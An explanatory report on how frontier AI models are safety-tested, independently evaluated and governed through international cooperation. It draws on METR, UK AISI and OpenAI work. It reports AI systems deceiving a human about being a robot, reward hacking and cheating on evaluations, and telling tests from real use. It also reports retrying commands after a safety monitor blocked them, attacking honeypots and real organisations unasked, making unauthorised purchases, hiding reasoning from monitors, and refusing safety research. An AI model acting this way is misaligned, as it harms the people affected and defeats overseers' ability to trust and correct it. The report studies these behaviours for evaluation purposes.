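# Safety testing, independent evaluation and international cooperation as safeguards for frontier AI

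## What are safety testing, independent evaluation and international cooperation meant to achieve?

Safety testing, independent evaluation and international cooperation are meant to guard against catastrophic harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Safety testing means examining a system for dangerous abilities and tendencies. In an independent evaluation, people outside the company that built the system test it themselves or check how the company tested it. International cooperation ranges from governments sharing test methods to rival states agreeing on limits and checking that the others keep them. The three are often combined because testing does little good if nobody trusts the results, and a company or country that tests carefully may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

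Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write text and code, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but isn't one now. In this report, "developer" means the company that trains a model and decides on its use and release.

### The risks

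One fear is that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Specialists who tested GPT-4 for this found that it sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, but that its answers were often too vague or too faulty to use, as OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two years later the answer had become less comfortable. In 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. (No test had shown that the models would. The companies could not show that they wouldn't, and acted on that.)

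The evidence on large cyberattacks has changed too. The experts OpenAI hired in 2023 found GPT-4 poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had exposed very real risks to cybersecurity, with the potential to disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He was describing his own company's product, and the disruption was only potential. But Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-associated groups have used AI tools in real cyber operations, although this evidence again comes from companies' own security analyses.

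Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers over many steps with little supervision) attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and that the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his extrapolation from the tendencies observed in the incident.

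### The vocabulary of testing

Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. They test three different things. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it is made to try its best, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. A behaviour evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into a network when given an unrelated task. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures against misuse or misbehaviour hold under pressure. For example, if the developer has trained the model to refuse criminals' requests, evaluators might test whether a persistent criminal can persuade it to help with hacking.

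A low score on a capability evaluation can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try hard enough to draw out its full ability. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation, and testers do it with tools, prompts, further training and computing power. For instance, they may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

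Developers then need a way to turn test scores into decisions. A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on its thresholds, its tests and the safeguards they trigger; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Typically, the developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To justify going ahead, the developer may make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would set out a claim (say, that the model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon), the test results that support it, and the assumptions it depends on.

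Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before public release. A safety test scheduled just before release comes too late to prevent harm the model causes during earlier internal use.

### The chain of reasoning

The argument for the three safeguards has four steps. If a model is dangerous, tests reveal it. A decision-maker acts on the result by adding safeguards, delaying release or stopping. An independent evaluator makes the result credible to people who have no reason to take the developer's word. International cooperation removes the advantage a company or country would gain by skipping the test. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

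Tests reveal danger only if testers can draw out what a model can do and the model acts in the test much as it will in real use. Neither is guaranteed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that safety researchers were testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Tests are still informative about some questions, though it takes work to find out which. Mallen, for example, thinks evaluators now have fairly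 strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to serve some long-term goal.

Somebody must have both the power and the will to hold a model back if a test result is to be acted on. Astra is evidence in both directions. After finding how good the model was at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive. Later, by Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Strictly, OpenAI didn't ignore a discovered danger here, because the testing was inconclusive. The simple version of the chain doesn't cover inconclusive results, so someone has to decide whether they count for or against the model.

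An outside evaluator makes a result believable only if they are independent, have enough access to judge it, and are free to report what they find. More than 100 AI researchers set out what independence requires in a public letter in September 2026, which The Straits Times covered in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They asked that evaluating organisations not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and take no payment that depends on the findings.

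Cooperation is meant to relieve competitive pressure, so it has to include everyone who could profit from staying out, and its members need a way to detect cheating. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. He also notes that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. States face the same problem on a larger scale and are less able to see inside one another's laboratories. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, observes that from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

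The argument needs all four links, so it is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others (the numbers are made up), all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The real situation is somewhat better, because some links help even when others fail. A conscientious developer that tests its own models and acts on the results prevents some harm even without outside evaluators or a treaty. The links also support one another, since a company that trusts its rivals to wait will find it easier to act on a bad result.

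A deeper objection is that all four could hold and still leave too much risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices by developers and societies can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate for what the companies are trying to build. If he is right, testing is mainly useful for finding out when to stop.

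### What outsiders add to a developer's own tests

Developers know their models better than anyone else does, so an outside assessor has to contribute something they lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may re-run selected tests, especially those where the model scored just below a threshold, or examine whether a test measures what the developer claims. A quiz on pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Assessors can also check the reasoning from results to conclusion for common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. OpenAI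 used this kind of help for gpt-oss, a model that it planned to let anyone download and modify. The company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outsiders review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments led to changes in the procedure, as OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A review on paper can miss problems because documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in operation.

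Robustness comes from outsiders using their own methods. Two teams reaching the same conclusion by different methods is better evidence than one team reaching it twice, and a team with different habits may find a danger that the developer never thought to look for. The Forum also includes adversarial testing under robustness, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would. Before the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, outside groups tested the model's autonomy, deception, hacking and ability to plan laboratory work. Some received versions without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

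Supplementation, the most modest of the functions, means that the developer brings in outside expertise it lacks, usually in biology or security. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave subject-matter experts a helpful-only model, let them try biological scenarios they devised, and had them score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

All of this can improve a developer's tests, but it doesn't necessarily make them more believable. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, outside assessments complement a developer's internal process rather than replace it, and the developer chooses when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. That will reassure someone who already trusts the company, but someone who suspects it of avoiding awkward questions will want to know who picked the questions, which the three functions don't specify.

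### From GPT-4 to "pacing the frontier"

An early outside test of a frontier model already raised much of what is argued about today. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to find out whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. It also tested component tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. In a now-famous episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites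 use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not train the model further for the task, and it never had the final version, which was better in some of the relevant respects. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says a reliable judgement would need both, and OpenAI released GPT-4 without them. So in 2023 there was already an outside evaluator, a serious test and an honest write-up, but not full elicitation, full access or any rule tying the release to the result.

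ARC's evaluation team became the independent nonprofit METR at the end of that year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the ability that the team had looked for in GPT-4 "autonomous replication and adaptation", and proposed measuring it so that developers could judge how much security and monitoring a model needs. Governments meanwhile founded their own testing institutes. By 2025 METR was doing more than measuring abilities. It wanted to judge whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, which a score alone can't establish, so it also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) records that the answers made its staff more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

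Amodei's essay of September 2026 brought the three safeguards together in one plan. He gave two reasons for writing it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. When people called for a pause in 2023, he writes, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time; now they could learn a great deal. He proposes "pacing" rather than halting, in three steps:

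1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access like an employee's. They verify that it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
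3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for others. METR staff had employee-level access there by October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

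In the chain, embedded evaluators address the problem of belief, and the two kinds of coordination address the problem of competition. None of these steps alone gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a model that fails its tests. Amodei called in June for governments to have that power, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, in the second part of his essay, he outlined a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself, so that the process never runs entirely on its own, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

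The global step is the least developed. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while maintaining export controls to keep its lead. The New Indian Express says the September essay doesn't resolve the tension between these aims. China would be agreeing to slow down alongside a rival that was openly trying to stay ahead of it.

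## How do evaluators measure what a model can do?

Any limit on dangerous models, whether a company sets it or governments agree on it, depends on measuring what the models can do. The evaluator starts with a harm, chooses tasks that stand in for it, and finds out how well people do on those tasks. The evaluator then gets the best performance possible out of the model, scores it, checks how the model got the score, and works out what the score implies about the harm. A mistake at any stage can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

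Most of these stages appear in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Agents have since made several of the stages harder. An evaluator testing a chatbot only has to judge its answers, but an agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. This software, called a harness or scaffold, includes the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which the model works. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is largely about how this changes evaluation.

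### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

UK AISI begins with risk modelling, also known as threat modelling, which traces the path from a capability to a harm. For a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, what they can already do and which steps an AI model would make easier. If the attacker is a beginner, the test prompts should read like a beginner's, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such people. If the attacker is a well-funded group, the evaluator should put more effort and better tools into the test, as the group would into its attack.

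The tasks need to cover every step toward causing harm. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Some steps are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators substitute safer tasks that require the same skills, and experts need to confirm the match.

Evaluators can run a great many short questions cheaply, but people don't use models that way, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. To test agents, UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe the model by hand. The most expensive design is a human uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working with existing tools such as internet search.

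Evaluators have limited time to test a model before its release, so UK AISI tests in tiers. The first tier consists of automated tests that take a few days. The second takes one or two weeks and includes manual work. The third involves several weeks of expert probing and perhaps an uplift study. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. This saves a lot of labour if the first tier catches every model that deserves a closer look, but UK AISI regards it as an open question whether it does.

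Flawed tasks can make a model's score too high or too low. If the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data, the score may reflect memory, a problem known as contamination. An agent that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test. Private or newly written tasks reduce the problem. Other tasks are broken, for example because a file is missing or the scoring requires a detail that the instructions omit. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough that evaluators should routinely check for them.

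### Comparing the model with people

A model's 40% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. UK AISI compares models with experts or novices, depending on the risk model, and sometimes with other AI models. Comparisons with people can be misleading if the participants have too little time, have no internet access or do not care how well they do.

METR, a nonprofit that began as the team that tested GPT-4, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. But they are new to the task, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends reading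 a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for an experienced member of the team.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

In the next step, elicitation, UK AISI adjusts prompts and settings, trains the model further on the relevant kind of task, gets around its safeguards and builds harnesses for it. It uses separate tasks for elicitation and the final test, since practising on the test would inflate the score. But it said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to match the best performance a motivated user might get from the model.

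The choice of harness can determine whether an agent shows an ability at all. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on attacking simulated networks, the model did better with a harness that used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long run as its record grows. An evaluator without compaction would have underestimated the model. The budget also affects performance. When UK AISI raised the budget in its own simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

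Measuring one model well can conflict with comparing several fairly. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should give it the best available harness, which may differ for each model. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing and report the harness and budget they used. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. This serves OpenAI's commercial interest by showing its products at their best, but tests for dangerous capabilities also need to measure a model's best performance.

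### Scoring and reading the transcripts

A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to score because the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't. For open-ended answers, UK AISI has experts write a rubric and a language model apply it. It then compares the model's marks with those of human experts. UK AISI also favours partial credit. If every model fails a hard task, a pass/fail score doesn't show whether any came close, but a count of completed sub-tasks can give some warning before the first full success.

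Deadlines and hopes can affect how people interpret results, so UK AISI preregisters its evaluations, writing down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its claims before it gets access to the model.

The evaluator then reads the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. The model may have passed a task by reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer without doing the intended work, or it may have failed because it refused or ran out of budget. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs in a full evaluation. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to correct the scores. This review is one reason a full evaluation takes at least a week or two. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also had an AI system review the model's reasoning,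 which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

UK AISI aims to decide in advance which test results would put a model above a threshold. The risk model has to connect those results to the threshold. For example, a model that can break into a test network poses more risk if a criminal can afford a thousand attempts than if only a laboratory can afford the computing power.

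For this reason, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, where evaluators can measure it, as well as the success rate. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $500 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $10,000 on average. This is cheap for a gang that expects a large ransom. But if each failed attempt alerts the defenders, the gang may be stopped before it succeeds. The same 5% success rate could therefore be alarming or nearly irrelevant depending on the consequences of failure, which more careful scoring would not reveal.

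### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability measurement is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long people take, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

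The measure relies on an empirical regularity. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. So for each model METR fits a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as predicting success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

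Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. Rearranging gives a form that is easier to use:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The bracket on the right is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon.

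Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, given as 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and even at 50%, so the log odds fall by ln 4, or about 1.39, over the 3.42 doublings from 27 to 289 minutes. β is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

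The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability:

| Chance of success | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Implied task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 3.4 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | 11.3 | about 7 seconds |

The curve can't be trusted at 99% reliability. It implies that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds, but this figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data that fix its shape, and METR had already found in 2025 that models succeeded almost 100% of the time on the shortest tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and the result would depend heavily on a few broken tasks. (If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% overall.) The gap between 289 minutes and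 27 is still credible, so for someone who needs a model to work four times out of five, the relevant horizon is about half an hour rather than five hours.

The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure is therefore predictable, and running the model again won't fix it.

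The constant slope is a simplification. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the tasks behind the Opus 4.5 figures follow the same pattern, its 27-minute horizon is near the top of the flat range, and the model may be only slightly more reliable on much shorter tasks than on half-hour ones.

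### How much the horizon depends on the evaluator

METR normally takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. The pseudonymous blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individuals, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this kind of error affects the estimated trend less than the level of the horizons.

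That helps forecasters more than it helps anyone who wants to define a threshold by time horizon. If a rule applied to models with a 40-hour horizon, an error of a factor of 2.3 would mean that a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. If horizons double every four months, that error equals nearly five months of progress in either direction, which is longer than the gap between some successive models.

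Another problem has been a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the specific number literally, partly because estimates of how long people need for long tasks are more often guesses. The journalist Timothy Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current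 tasks.

Cheating may be the worst difficulty, because more capable models can find shortcuts that weaker ones miss. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On METR's ReAct harness, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR reported that its estimate of the model's horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats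 such attempts.

None of the obvious ways to score a run in which the model cheated is right. If METR counts the run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a different skill. Leaving it out removes tasks selectively, probably the hard ones, where models are most likely to cheat. In a risk assessment, the cheating is also relevant because finding an exploit in a test environment is itself a hacking ability. The evaluator may therefore end up with an unreliable measurement of software engineering but rather good evidence of hacking ability.

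### Harder tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from an expanded set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, as evidence on whether AI could speed up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold every year. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures of minutes and hours.

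Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, and it is much easier to reward a program that passes its tests than a research idea whose value may not be clear for a year. However, METR rated the design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated the best work clearly below.

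The oldest criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the original tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and real ones, and agrees that models do worse on messier work.

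OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides figures from real work to compare with the benchmark. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures put the 50% horizon for research at OpenAI at about two to four hours, not a week. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

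Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% reliability, he puts the real-world horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as high. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to forecast automated research, but a weaker reason to relax about misuse. An intruder doesn't need good judgment about research directions and finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so in those respects hacking is more like METR's tidy tasks than like daily work at OpenAI.

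### A simulated attack from start to finish

UK AISI's "The Last Ones" tests hacking more directly. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for an agent to attack, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. UK AISI reports how many out of ten attempts a model completes. Separate challenges might show that a model has each necessary skill, but the range tests whether it can combine those skills, remember what it has learned about the network and recover when something fails.

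If a model succeeded at each of the 32 steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole attack in only 19% of attempts. At 98% per step it would complete 52%, and at 99% about 72%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the pattern is similar. A small improvement in the model can therefore produce a large jump in completed attacks, and a model that has never completed one may be quite close to doing so. Evaluators thus have good reason to report how many steps a model completes as well as how many attacks.

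Ten attempts is also a small sample, so ten failures are much stronger evidence that a model can't succeed reliably than that it can't succeed at all. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty attempts against different companies would expect about five successes.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

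In biology, the main question is often how much a model helps a person, because the task involves physical work and equipment as well as knowledge. Time horizons and cyber ranges don't measure this. Hong and colleagues studied it in a randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Because participants were assigned at random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI and not to who chose to use it.

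The trial showed no benefit from AI on its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. These percentages fit 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, a difference of one person.

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. It is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. A smaller effect could matter a great deal if many people tried, since a catastrophe might need only one of them to succeed.

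Some companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices from their models. The trial doesn't show that they were wrong, because its null result has an interval wide enough to include both no help at all and help that a cautious company would want to prevent.

The trial also doesn't cover newer models or people who already have some training. Trials like this take too long to repeat for every release, so UK AISI uses human studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests. One could treat the mid-2025 models' scores on biology questions as a level at which novices got no large benefit in the laboratory. If a model scored far higher, the trial would offer little reassurance, and evaluators would have to run another one.

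## How do evaluators test how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold?

In UK AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, the institute told models to take control of the research computers in a simulated company, without telling them how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. So the Astra models can break into a well-defended network, at least with their safeguards off. A behaviour evaluation is needed to find out whether they would break into a network without being asked to.

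In a behaviour evaluation, evaluators give the model an ordinary task, leave a forbidden option available and count how often the model takes it. The resulting rate has to be interpreted differently from a capability score. One success in a capability evaluation proves that the model has the ability, and evaluators may push the model as hard as they like to get it. Pushing would invalidate a behaviour evaluation, because a model that attacks a network when told to has shown only skill and obedience.

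### Building a scenario with a real choice

Evaluators look for many kinds of bad behaviour. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The tests for these behaviours are built in similar ways, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains several clear examples.

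One test uses Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands from OpenAI's coding agent and blocks those it judges unsafe. Each run begins just after Auto-review has refused a command. The agent can stop, look for a safer route, retry nearly the same command or exploit a badly configured block. OpenAI counts retrying and exploiting as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying. Astra did not fail in any run.

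A harder test leaves the rule unstated and makes breaking it more tempting. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, and planted a second copy of the hidden text in a nearby system outside the assignment. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone however often it fails at the real problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had picked the cases most likely to provoke cheating, so Sol's 55.4% is weak evidence of how often it cheats in normal use.

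Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly change how often it causes harm. In simulated office work, Sol caused harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%. Evaluators therefore have to report the instructions along with the rate.

Rare misbehaviour can still matter, so evaluators need many runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and at that rate an agent that did a million such tasks would misbehave about 10,000 times. More runs make the estimate more precise only for the scenarios tested, so evaluators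 also need varied scenarios.

Graders then assess the transcripts. They often can't tell deliberate deception from an honest mistake by looking only at the model's actions, so they also read its chain of thought. That evidence has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. A drop in detected misbehaviour could therefore be partly due to graders missing more of it.

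Refusals also complicate grading. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to engage with the research, and a model that declines the work has no opportunity to sabotage it. UK AISI later ran its sabotage test on Astra and again found no sabotage. It also found very few refusals, which makes the Astra result somewhat more informative.

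### Attacks that nobody asked for

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published the most worrying result so far on how a widely released model behaves. It had reason to look for such behaviour because, as it disclosed, agents in one of its own cyber tests in July had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Other developers had reported similar incidents, some involving supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

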